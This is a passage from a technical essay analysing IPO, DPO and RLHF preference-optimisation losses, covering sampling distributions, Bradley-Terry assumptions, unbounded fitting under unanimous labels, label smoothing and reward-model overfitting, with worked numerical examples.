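The cancellation requires both responses to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Otherwise, the responses it is compared with are not a fair sample from μ, and a response's recorded win rate isn't w(y). Sampling both responses from the same model meets this condition, but pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's does not.

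In the cycle from the previous section, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. With equal sampling, all three have an average win rate of 50%, so the reference policy is optimal under IPO's objective. Suppose labellers never compare C with A. The IPO loss is then lowest when βh is 0.3 for A over B and 0.3 for B over C. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the policy gives A 44%, B 32% and C 24%. This is the same kind of error as in the Bradley-Terry fit, which also ranked A first on these data.

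The sampling distribution must also include every response that the reference policy can generate. If it leaves one out, the loss does not constrain that response's probability. Azar and colleagues show in their appendix that infinitely many policies then minimise the loss.

### A straight line in place of the logistic curve

The cycle example used a fact about the IPO loss on a single pair. If a share p of labellers prefers one response, the loss on that pair is lowest where

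βh = p − 1/2

With 80% agreement and β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 3, compared with 13.9 for DPO. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) accordingly describes the IPO loss as linear regression on the probability that a response wins.

According to *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025), the logistic loss can fit every pair exactly only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and IPO's squared loss can do so only if win probabilities equal one half plus a multiple of a score difference. In this sense, IPO also has a preference model, in which win probability is a straight-line function of the score difference instead of Bradley-Terry's S-shaped curve.

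IPO's straight line does not obviously describe people's preferences better than the Bradley-Terry model does. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the line implies that A beats C 110% of the time. If A actually beats C 80% of the time, and the three responses are equally common, IPO's best fit is 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 90% for A over C. The Bradley-Terry fit is 73%, 73% and 87%, which is closer on all three pairs.

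A defender of IPO can fairly reply that its goal is to favour responses with high average win rates, not to predict individual comparisons. With independent sampling, the straight line recovers those win rates exactly, even if it fits individual pairs badly. The assumptions that need defending are then the choice of average win rate as the goal and of μ as the opponent.

### The ranking can change with the sampling distribution

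In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that for any fixed sampling distribution μ that gives every response some probability, there are preferences under which one response beats every other but IPO ranks a different one first.

For three equally common responses, their construction gives these preferences:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
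|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| B | 41.7% | 50% | 91.7% | 61.1% |
| C | 41.7% | 8.3% | 50% | 33.3% |

Most people prefer A to B and A to C, but B beats C so heavily that B has the highest average win rate. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO assigns probabilities of 35% to A, 61% to B and 4% to C.

A has a higher win rate than B if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, and a lower one if C makes up more. A developer can therefore reverse IPO's ranking of the two strong responses by adding weak ones to the dataset, even if nobody's opinion of A or B changes.

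Chen and colleagues also show that a suitable μ always exists when one response beats all the others. Drawing nearly all the samples from that response is enough, because every other response is then compared mostly with one it usually loses to. This μ depends on the preferences the developer is trying to learn, although a well-trained model already reflects them in part, since it writes good responses more often than bad ones. A complete ranking is harder to guarantee, because for some preferences without cycles, no sampling distribution that includes every response makes IPO reproduce the whole order.

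IPO keeps the right order for any μ if preferences satisfy strong transitivity, the requirement from the previous section. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy it. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so it does at least as well on average, however μ weights the opponents.

Even then, μ affects how far the policy moves. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the best, good and worst responses. With β = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of the best response over the good one by 7.7 if the three are equally common in samples from μ. The factor is 9.3 if 80% of the samples are the best response and 10% are each of the others, and 5.3 if 80% are the worst response and 10% are each of the others.

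DPO's policy is the same in all three cases. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO's result is independent of μ exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. So when the assumption that IPO drops is true, DPO benefits from it by recovering the same scores from any mix of comparisons. Both methods depend on the mix when the assumption is false.

In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept IPO's loss formula but replaced the fixed μ with the policy being trained, so that each new response is compared with others from the same policy. They prove that the solution becomes a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy can beat once the KL penalties are counted. With the preferences in the table, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, this version of IPO gives A 60%, B 34% and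 C 6%. The most likely response is now A, which beats both others.

Updating μ in rounds can make the policy oscillate or concentrate nearly all its probability on one response. Chen and colleagues analyse a procedure in which developers train a policy to completion, sample from it, collect new preferences and train again. Their condition implies that the policy keeps oscillating when β is below about 0.17, provided that preferences form the 80% cycle, the reference stays fixed and all samples come from the latest policy. The concentration on one response can occur when preferences are strongly transitive. Chen and colleagues saw both patterns in simulations based on HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. However, they obtained cycles by choosing at random which quality to compare for each pair, so the simulations don't show how often real preferences would cause oscillation.

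### RLHF and DPO also rank by average win rate

As the previous section mentioned, Bradley-Terry scores also rank responses by average win rate when pairs come independently from μ. To see why, let r be the set of scores that minimises the reward model's loss. Setting the derivative with respect to r(i) to zero gives the first line below, and rearranging gives the second:

Σ μ(j) [p(i beats j) − σ(r(i) − r(j))] = 0

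w(i) = Σ μ(j) σ(r(i) − r(j))

Both sums run over all responses j. The right-hand side of the second line is the same increasing function of r(i) for every response, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. This holds whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true.

DPO has the same condition with βu(i) in place of r(i). For IPO, the condition is

w(i) = Σ μ(j) [1/2 + βu(i) − βu(j)]

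All three methods choose scores whose predictions match each response's average win rate. RLHF and DPO predict with a logistic curve, and IPO predicts with a straight line. If data is unlimited, the models are unrestricted and each loss has a minimum, all three methods rank the responses in the same order.

That order ranks responses by the ratio of their final probability to their probability under the reference policy. A response with a modest win rate can therefore still be the most likely one if the reference policy strongly favoured it.

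The spacing between the responses' probabilities does differ. In the example with three 80% preferences, RLHF and DPO with β = 1 give A 66%, B 25% and C 9%, while IPO with β = 1 gives 40%, 33% and 27%. Much of this difference is a matter of units. Near 50%, the log-odds change about four times as fast as the probability, so for closely matched responses IPO needs a β about a quarter as large to move as far as DPO. With β = 0.25, IPO gives 61%, 27% and 12%. Running both methods at the same β therefore does not apply equally strong penalties.

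Voting theory has long used win rates. In the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, a candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Dividing a candidate's points by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives its average win rate against equally common opponents. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count when all pairs are equally common, and credited Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal with similar results from 2014. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also proves this.

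Critics have used this result against RLHF. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) imagines five people choosing a colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. The Borda count gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favours red, although three of the five people prefer blue to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, also lists the failure to choose an option that beats every other as a known weakness of RLHF.

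IPO has the same weakness. With equally common colours, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, it gives red 65%, blue 33% and green 2%. Replacing the Bradley-Terry model with IPO would not satisfy someone who thinks the majority's favourite should win.

A win rate also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Poorer students need the information badly, but each comparison counts equally, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. IPO would have the same effect, since it maximises the win rate by design.

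Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average satisfaction such rules can lose in the worst case. They assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own scores, which is a weaker assumption than one shared set of scores. The worst-case loss from the Borda count, which picks the response with the highest average win rate, grows as people's choices become more decisive. In their analysis, RLHF and DPO reduce to the Borda count when nothing limits the KL divergence. IPO without its penalty also picks the response with the highest average win rate, so its different formula for scores does not avoid this loss.

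One result appears to contradict this literature. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that when a single person judges each comparison, RLHF gives the top rank to a response that beats every other. This is probably because every pair then has a clear winner in the data. If all pairs are equally common, a response that wins all its recorded comparisons has the highest possible win count. The guarantee would not help a response that only a narrow majority prefers to the others, because it would lose many of its recorded comparisons.

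Like the derivation of IPO, the shared ranking depends on independent sampling. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the link with the Borda count to other ways of choosing pairs. When sampling is not independent, DPO and IPO can disagree. Suppose labellers compare only three pairs of responses: A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 25%, and C beats D 25%. DPO adds the log-odds, 4.60 − 1.10 − 1.10 = 2.40, and ranks A above D. IPO adds the distances from one half, 0.49 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.01, and ranks D very slightly above A.

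### Checking the four-response example

The IPO paper contains one example in which DPO and IPO favour different responses. Azar and colleagues chose preferences that form a cycle among the first three responses, while the fourth beats all of them:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 49.75% |
| Response 2 | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 37.75% |
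| Response 3 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 43.75% |
| Response 4 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 68.75% |

They report that, with β = 0.1, IPO picks response 4 and DPO picks response 1. They say this is because response 1's 99% win rate over response 2 heavily skews DPO in its favour.

The average win rates in the table assume that all four responses are equally common in μ. On that assumption, and with the uniform reference that the paper uses, the best policies can be worked out by hand:

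| | IPO, β = 0.1 | Exact DPO, β = 0.1 | Averaged log-odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 12% | under 0.1% | 10% |
| Response 2 | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Response 3 | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Response 4 | 78% | over 99.9% | 90% |

IPO does choose response 4, as claimed, but exact DPO does not choose response 1. The scores that minimise the logistic loss are about −0.02, −0.54, −0.28 and 0.83 for responses 1 to 4, so exact DPO favours response 4 even more strongly than IPO does.

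The paper doesn't state μ for this example, but no choice of μ would make the result hold for exact solutions. Response 1 has a higher win rate than response 4 only if response 2 makes up more than 51% of the samples, and IPO trained on the same distribution would then also put response 1 above response 4. Stopping DPO early doesn't obviously explain the result either. With equal sampling, the first exact gradient step raises only response 4, because only response 4 has a win rate above 50%.

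Azar and colleagues' explanation fits the averaged log-odds better than it fits the DPO loss. A 99% win rate has log-odds of 4.6, which can dominate an average. When all responses are sampled equally often, response 4 still comes first, but if response 2 made up 30% of the samples and the others were equally common, response 1 would overtake response 4. The averaged log-odds equal DPO's scores only when the Bradley-Terry model holds, and this example is designed to violate it.

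Azar and colleagues also report that DPO, unlike IPO, fails to stay near the uniform reference when β is large. But on these preferences, exact DPO with β = 10 stays close to uniform, giving the four responses probabilities of 25%, 24%, 24% and 27%.

The published run may have used a limited sample of judgements in which some pairs came up more often than others, or in which one response never lost. That could explain why β had no effect on DPO, and perhaps also why DPO picked response 1. Azar and colleagues did not release their code or say how many judgements they drew, so a hand calculation can only rule out the table of preferences itself as the cause, because every response in the table loses at least a quarter of its comparisons with some other response.

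## Why can DPO ignore its penalty?

DPO can ignore its penalty when some response in the training data never loses a comparison. Each response in the four-response example has some chance of losing, but in a small sample of judgements one of them might win every time. The mechanism is easiest to see with one prompt and two responses.

Suppose a share p of labellers prefers the first response, and let h be the log-ratio gap in its favour. As in the earlier examples, each loss is lowest at a gap that depends on p:

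DPO: h = log(p / (1 − p)) / β

IPO: h = (2p − 1) / (2β)

The table gives these gaps for β = 1. It also gives the probability of the first response under the resulting policy, if the reference policy gives each response 50%.

| Share preferring the first response | DPO: best h | DPO: probability | IPO: best h | IPO: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 0.30 | 57% |
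| 99% | 4.60 | 99% | 0.49 | 62% |
| 100% | infinite | 100% | 0.50 | 62% |

For any other β, the gaps are those in the table divided by β. With β = 10, DPO's gap for a 99% preference falls to 0.46, and its ideal policy writes the first response 61% of the time instead of 99%. In the last row, DPO's gap is infinite, so dividing it by β changes nothing, and the ideal policy never writes the second response however large β is. IPO's ideal policy writes it 38% of the time with β = 1 and 49% with β = 10.

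DPO can ignore its penalty because the penalty is finite, while the Bradley-Terry score difference for a 100% preference is infinite and outweighs it at any β. For example, a policy that always gives the first response has a KL divergence of log 2 from the reference, so its penalty is about 0.69β. IPO maximizes the average win rate, which cannot exceed 100%, so a large enough β always keeps the policy near the reference.

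### Small samples often look unanimous

The few labels a dataset has for a pair of responses often all agree, even though people may rarely agree completely about which response is better. If a share p of people prefers one response, the chance that n independent labels all agree is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True preference | One label | Three labels | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 28% | 0.6% |
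| 80% | 100% | 52% | 11% |
| 95% | 100% | 86% | 60% |

Most preference datasets for language models have only one label per pair, so the recorded preference for each pair is always unanimous. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness as an example. It shows that on such data the policies that minimise the DPO loss do not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

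Changing the type of penalty does not help either. The f-DPO family of methods replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance between policies, but with one label per pair, every valid member has the same problem.

Collecting more labels per pair solves the problem quickly when the preference is close, but slowly when it is strong. With ten labels, a 60% preference almost always produces some disagreement, but a 95% preference still produces unanimous labels about 60% of the time.

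### Three responses and three comparisons

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on three responses, a, b and c, with one recorded judgement for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. Their policy had one adjustable number per response. They trained it with Adam, a standard optimiser, for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. At every β they tried, DPO produced a policy that always chose a.

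IPO's solution can be worked out by hand. Its loss has a target of 1/(2β) for each of the three gaps, but the gap between a and c must equal the sum of the other two, so no policy can meet all three targets. The best compromise has a gap of 1/(3β) between neighbours and 2/(3β) between a and c. From a uniform reference, this gives:

| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 33% | 32% |
| 1 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
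| 0.1 | 96% | 3% | 0.1% |

IPO can therefore also produce a nearly deterministic policy, but only if the developer chooses a small β.

The experiment confirms the calculation, but it is an extreme case of repeated training. Each step used a batch of nine comparisons, drawn with replacement from a dataset of three. Over 18,000 steps, training used each comparison about 54,000 times. Developers usually train language models on each preference pair only a few times.

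Azar and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a response never wins and DPO drives its probability to zero. They expect this case to be more common in real data, because many responses appear in only one comparison. Suppose a and b have each beaten the other once, and c has lost its only comparison, against a. DPO's solution gives a and b 50% each and c 0% at every β, although one loss is weak evidence for ruling c out. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO gives a and b 38% each and c 23%.

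The dataset printed for their experiment on this case must contain an error, though. It lists only two judgements, a over b and b over a. On those judgements, both losses are lowest when a and b keep their reference odds, and neither loss affects c's score. The published curves, in which c's probability falls, probably come from a dataset in which c lost a comparison.

### Is the Bradley-Terry model to blame?

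Azar and colleagues explain the failure in two ways. In their introduction, they attribute it to the Bradley-Terry model. Later, they attribute it to the combination of an unbounded Ψ (the function that turns win probabilities into rewards) and the lack of a separate reward model. The later explanation is closer to the truth, because DPO can fail this way even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

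In the example with two responses, the Bradley-Terry model can represent an 80% preference exactly. But if a developer collects only one label, DPO has no finite target, because one label is not enough to tell 80% from 100%.

Hu and colleagues' experiments used the same three pairs and the same kind of policy as the three-response experiment, but their preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, with true win rates of 67% for a over b, 75% for b over c and 86% for a over c. The reference policy gave the three responses 40%, 40% and 20%. DPO stayed at the reference with β = 100 and put all its probability on a with β = 0.00001. They also prove that if every response has some chance of beating every other, DPO's solution approaches the reference as β grows. IPO has the same property without that condition.

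A false preference model doesn't necessarily cause the failure either. If the three recorded judgements form a cycle, no Bradley-Terry scores can predict all three, yet DPO stays at the reference policy, as it does with the evenly sampled 80% cycle. Azar and colleagues mention this dataset but ran their experiment on the consistent ranking, which Bradley-Terry scores can fit as closely as one likes. In this small example, DPO ignores its penalty when the recorded judgements are consistent, but not when they form a cycle.

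DPO has no finite solution if the responses to a prompt can be split into two groups where labellers compared at least one pair across the groups and the same group won every such comparison. Raising the scores of the whole winning group then always lowers the loss. If no such split exists, the best gaps are finite, and a larger β makes them smaller.

| | Each response wins some judgements in every pair | One judgement per pair |
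|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model true | DPO obeys β | DPO ignores β if one group always beats the rest |
| Bradley-Terry model false | DPO obeys β | DPO ignores β if one group always beats the rest |

The two rows are the same. Chen and colleagues support the left-hand column by proving that DPO has a unique solution for the preference tables they study, even if those tables don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

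Replacing the Bradley-Terry model with another model of scores would not necessarily help. If the model assumed normally distributed noise in labellers' judgements instead of Gumbel noise, the loss would use the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic curve. The loss would still keep falling as h grew, because the cumulative normal curve also approaches 100% without reaching it.

By contrast, some losses that use score differences stop decreasing once the gap is large enough. One is sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which Calandriello and colleagues write as max(0, 1 − βh). The loss is zero once βh reaches 1, so widening the gap further doesn't reduce it.

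Unbounded fitting therefore occurs when the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and one response in a pair is always preferred in the data. Azar and colleagues are right that IPO removes the problem. IPO differs from DPO in both its goal and the shape of its loss, but the finite target is what prevents unbounded fitting.

### Early stopping, single passes and shared parameters

The argument so far is about the policy that minimises the loss, but real training may stop long before reaching it. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the overfitting they describe.

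How much it helps depends on how fast the gap grows. For a pair with one label, the slope of the DPO loss is −β(1 − σ(βh)), which shrinks towards zero as h grows. Suppose training adjusts h directly by gradient descent in small steps, starting from zero. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, then

βh + exp(βh) − 1 = β²t

After a while, h grows only with the logarithm of t:

| β | DPO: h at t = 10,000 | DPO: h at t = 1,000,000 | IPO: h at either time |
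|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 92 | 5 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.05 |

Training a hundred times as long at most doubles DPO's gap here. A larger β also gives a smaller gap at both times, even though β has no effect on the final policy. This would help explain why developers find that β matters in DPO. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which partly cancels the slowdown, so real gaps can grow faster than in the table.

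With early stopping, how far the policy moves depends on the length of training as well as on β. A developer can tune the length by testing saved versions of the model.

The argument is weaker still when training makes only a single pass through the data, because each step then uses a pair that the model has not yet trained on. On average, that step is the same as one computed from the true preference probabilities, which give DPO a finite target for an 80% preference. This is no longer true from the second pass onwards, because the model has already adjusted to the labels it sees. Even a single pass does not help with pairs on which everyone really agrees.

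Shared parameters have a similar effect. A language model doesn't have a separate adjustable number for each response, so training on one prompt changes its behaviour on others. Suppose 100 prompts are so similar that the model treats them alike, and each has one label and an underlying preference of 80% for the same kind of response. About 80 labels will favour that kind and 20 the other. Training on these prompts is like training on a single pair with mixed labels, and DPO's best gap is about 1.39/β. This protection is lost if the model learns to distinguish the prompts and fit each label separately, as a large network trained for many passes may do.

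Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, group these effects with weight decay, which penalises large parameters, as hidden constraints on training. They argue that these constraints explain why DPO models still resemble the reference policy in practice. But the constraints undermine the proof that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF, because that proof allows the policy to take any form. In a small experiment, they added the same weight decay to DPO and to RLHF with ideal scores. Without weight decay, the two methods learned almost identical policies, and the gap between those policies widened as weight decay increased.

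These practical limits can therefore prevent DPO from reaching a deterministic policy, but they do not make it solve the problem it was designed for. Hu, He and Wipf note that IPO may be affected similarly, since its derivation also assumes an unrestricted policy. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) derives the DPO loss from a Gaussian estimation problem instead, and this derivation remains valid under such constraints. It cannot change where the loss is lowest, but it shows that DPO's value need not depend on its original link to RLHF.

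### Label smoothing works almost as well as IPO here

A developer can also give DPO a finite target directly through label smoothing, which treats each recorded judgement as slightly uncertain by giving the chosen response a weight of 1 − ε and the rejected one a weight of ε. The resulting method, conservative DPO, gives each pair the same loss as if a share 1 − ε of labellers had preferred the chosen response. Its target for h is log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, or 2.2/β when ε = 0.1.

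*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that IPO can be read in the same way. Apart from a constant factor, IPO's loss is the squared difference between βh and the log-odds of a 62% preference. In effect, IPO treats every label as if 62% of people agreed with it. The paper concludes that IPO keeps its penalty only because of these soft labels, and that the squared loss is not needed.

The three-response experiment confirms this. With ε = 0.38, conservative DPO has the same target as IPO on a single pair. On the ranking a, b, c with β = 1, its solution is 45%, 32% and 23%, the same as IPO's to the nearest percentage point. Conservative DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve, so this is further evidence that the model does not cause unbounded fitting.

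One drawback of smoothing is that the developer must choose ε without knowing how many labellers would really agree. Another is that the most likely response can have a low reward even when the model fits the data well. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives an example in which this happens with conservative DPO, while ordinary DPO can put probability on high-reward responses.

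Another remedy is to put a KL penalty back into the loss. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) does this with the KL divergence averaged over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. This divergence becomes infinite if the trained policy gives zero probability to a response that the reference policy can produce, so the penalty can outweigh the drop in the DPO loss from a larger gap. With two responses, a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and a penalty weight of 1, training on a single label raises the preferred response's probability to 75% instead of 100%.

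IPO and conservative DPO both prevent an infinite gap, but a finite gap doesn't guarantee that the policy stays near the reference. Asadi and colleagues point out that these losses set only one condition for two probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response 2% and the rejected one 1%. With β = 1, the IPO loss on this pair is zero if the trained policy gives them 3.3% and 1%. It is also zero if the policy gives them 0.033% and 0.01%, with nearly all the remaining probability on responses that nobody compared.

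### IPO's uniform target

IPO's finite target has a drawback when each pair has only one label. The target gap is then 1/(2β) for every pair, whether the recorded choice reflects a 51% preference or a 99% one. If the developer knew the true proportions, the target would be 0.01/β for the first and 0.49/β for the second.

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that IPO's fixed target exaggerates weak preferences and understates clear ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 51% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.04 and a 99% preference to one of 4.6. IPO's target for βh is 0.5 for both, which is about 12 times too large for the weak preference and nine times too small for the clear one. Changing β cannot correct both errors, because it scales every gap by the same factor. If each pair is labelled only once, nearly half the labels on 51% preferences favour the less popular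 response, and IPO moves the model just as far towards those responses.

DPO does not distinguish the two preferences either, because a single label gives it an infinite target in both cases. The uniform target is therefore a weakness compared with a method that is given the strength of each preference, but not compared with DPO trained to its limit.

DPO and IPO share a related limitation. Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, no loss in a broad family that includes both can improve the policy on prompts where the reference is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference is already ideal. They call a policy ideal when its odds match people's preferences. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference already writes it 80% of the time. With β = 1, DPO with accurate proportions raises this to 94%, and IPO with a single label for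 that response raises it to 87%. Whether this increase is a fault depends on the goal, because RLHF with exact scores would also raise it to 94%.

Several methods try to set a different target for each pair. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) replaces IPO's fixed margin with one that depends on the strength of the preference. But a margin does not always limit the gap. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) describes methods that subtract a margin γ inside the logistic loss, giving −log σ(βh − γ). Training then pushes harder until βh passes γ, but the loss keeps falling however large h gets.

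Rho's method first trains a reward model to estimate how strong each preference is, then gives weak preferences more weight in the DPO loss and clear ones less. If the preference proportions are accurate, this weighting moves DPO's targets in the intended direction. But when a pair has only one label, a positive weight changes only how fast the gap grows, and the target remains infinite. The method also requires the separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid.

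## Does a separate reward model protect RLHF from overfitting?

Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids DPO's unbounded fitting in practice because its reward model underfits. When every judgement on a pair agrees, the best-fitting score difference is infinite, but training stops at a finite one. A large enough β can then outweigh that difference in RLHF's second stage. They argue that DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

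They present this as an observation about practice. As evidence, they cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on the importance of regularising the reward model (keeping it from fitting its data too closely). Their own experiments compare DPO with IPO.

### How an underfitted reward keeps the penalty working

Suppose a single labeller has compared two responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. If Δ is the difference between their reward scores, RLHF's best policy has a log-ratio gap of Δ/β. If the developer adds a penalty of λΔ²/2 to the reward model's loss, the loss is lowest at a finite Δ, which is 1.63 for λ = 0.1 and 3.36 for λ = 0.01. The table gives the resulting probability of the preferred response.

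| Score difference Δ | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.63 | over 99.9% | 84% | 54% |
| 3.36 | over 99.9% | 97% | 58% |
| Infinite (no penalty on Δ) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a finite difference, β works as intended. With an infinite one, RLHF ignores β just as DPO does.

Developers have several ways to keep scores finite. Weight decay indirectly discourages large scores. Stopping after one or two passes through the data ends training while the scores are still growing. Developers can also cap the scores, or divide them by their standard deviation so that an inflated scale doesn't outweigh the penalty. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't help, because only the differences between scores matter.

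The network also limits the scores. Because each response usually appears in only one comparison, a reward model has to predict scores from features that many responses share. Sun and colleagues compare this to a sports analyst predicting a new team's strength from its players and funding. The predicted difference between two responses' scores stays finite if labellers disagree about similar responses, as it does with the shared parameters of a DPO policy.

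None of this requires a separate reward model. A developer can add the same penalty on βh to the DPO loss, and the two methods then learn the same policy if the policy can take any form. In the example, DPO with λ = 0.1 and β = 1 also gives the preferred response a probability of 84%.

Early stopping doesn't consistently favour RLHF either. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the score difference directly, as it adjusted h in the previous section's calculation. When the number of steps times the learning rate is 10,000, the difference has reached 9.2. If RLHF's second stage then finds the best policy for that score difference, the gaps are:

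| β | RLHF: h | DPO: h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 | 46 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.4 |

RLHF responds more strongly to β, because β is not used in training the reward model. But with β = 0.1, RLHF moves twice as far from the reference policy as DPO.

### Is a reward model easier to regularise?

A separate reward model could still help if scores are simpler to learn than policies. Shi and colleagues study a task in which the model writes two tokens and the score for the first depends on only k of its d features. After n comparisons, a reward model restricted to a few features has a squared error of order k log d / n, while DPO's is of order d/n. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, k log d is about 345, roughly a third of d, though these formulas omit constants. DPO cannot benefit from the same restriction because a policy writing the first token must allow for the possible second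 tokens, which can involve all the features.

The advantage is less certain for methods that are practical to run. Searching for the best small set of features takes a lot of computation, and the faster standard method has a proven error bound of order √(k log d / n). Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO's error cannot beat d/n applies only when n is at least about d². With that many comparisons, the faster method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's.

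*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also finds that, for linear scores, RLHF's error depends on the number of reward parameters, while DPO's depends on the number of policy parameters.

Shi and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model. Both reached at least 85% accuracy on the training pairs, but when comparisons were few, the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implied scores did. This is evidence that DPO overfits more in the textbook sense, though it comes from a small model. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments by Razin and colleagues on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, where DPO was again worse at learning the reward.

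*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* comes closer to testing Azar and colleagues' claim. Its method trains a reward model, then trains the policy on existing data so that the policy's implied scores match the reward model's. If the reward model's scores for two responses differ by 1.63, the target for h is 1.63/β instead of infinity. The policy never generates new responses to score, so the method separates the effect of having a reward model from the effect of sampling during training.

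The paper reports that distillation made training more robust to variations in data quality and gave small but consistent gains even on unbiased data. It concludes that explicit reward modelling is a powerful way to regularise training. This supports Azar and colleagues, but a direct test would also need to vary how closely the reward model fits its comparisons and check whether a closer fit weakens the penalty.

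Experiments by Gao and colleagues offer another indirect check. They always labelled the response with the higher true score as preferred, so no finite scores could have minimised the reward model's loss. Yet the KL penalty still made the policy stop earlier, so the learned scores must have been small enough for the penalty to matter, as Azar and colleagues would expect. The penalty did not improve the true score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, however, so a working penalty is not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

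### Reward models overfit too

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example of how a reward model can mislead RLHF. Three responses, A, B and C, have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times, but A with C only once.

C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the best-fitting score for C is infinitely higher than A's, despite all the evidence that A is good, and RLHF puts all its probability on C whatever the value of β. As with DPO, a shortage of comparisons is enough to cause this.

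Stopping training early avoids the mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one step of gradient descent from equal scores, the scores rank the responses by wins minus losses. Suppose A beats B 731 times, loses to B 269 times and loses once to C. Wins minus losses are then 461 for A, 1 for C and −462 for B, so A ranks first. However, one step may leave the score differences far from their true values.

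Zhu and colleagues also trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A reward model of 6 billion parameters labelled the comparisons in place of humans. The smaller models' loss on held-out comparisons began to rise after one or two passes over the training data.

They then picked the version of each reward model with the lowest held-out loss and used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against it. The true score still began to fall within a few thousand steps. Early stopping had dealt with overfitting to the training data, but it did not prevent over-optimisation. This seriously weakens the idea that an underfitted reward model keeps RLHF safe.

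Iterative data smoothing, a proposed remedy, gradually replaces the recorded labels with the reward model's predictions. In the language-model experiments, each new label was 30% the old label and 70% the current prediction. If a pair appears many times in the data, the reward model adjusts the pair's scores before the label has changed much. If a pair is rare, its label moves towards 50% first, so the reward model learns little from it.

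With smoothing, the held-out loss kept falling until training converged, and the true score kept rising during PPO. But smoothing also depends on when training stops. In Zhu and colleagues' simplified equations, the only stable end point for a pair gives both responses the same score and sets the label to 50%. So training has to end after the scores fit the common pairs but before the labels for those pairs move close to 50%.

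### The policy exploits the reward model's errors

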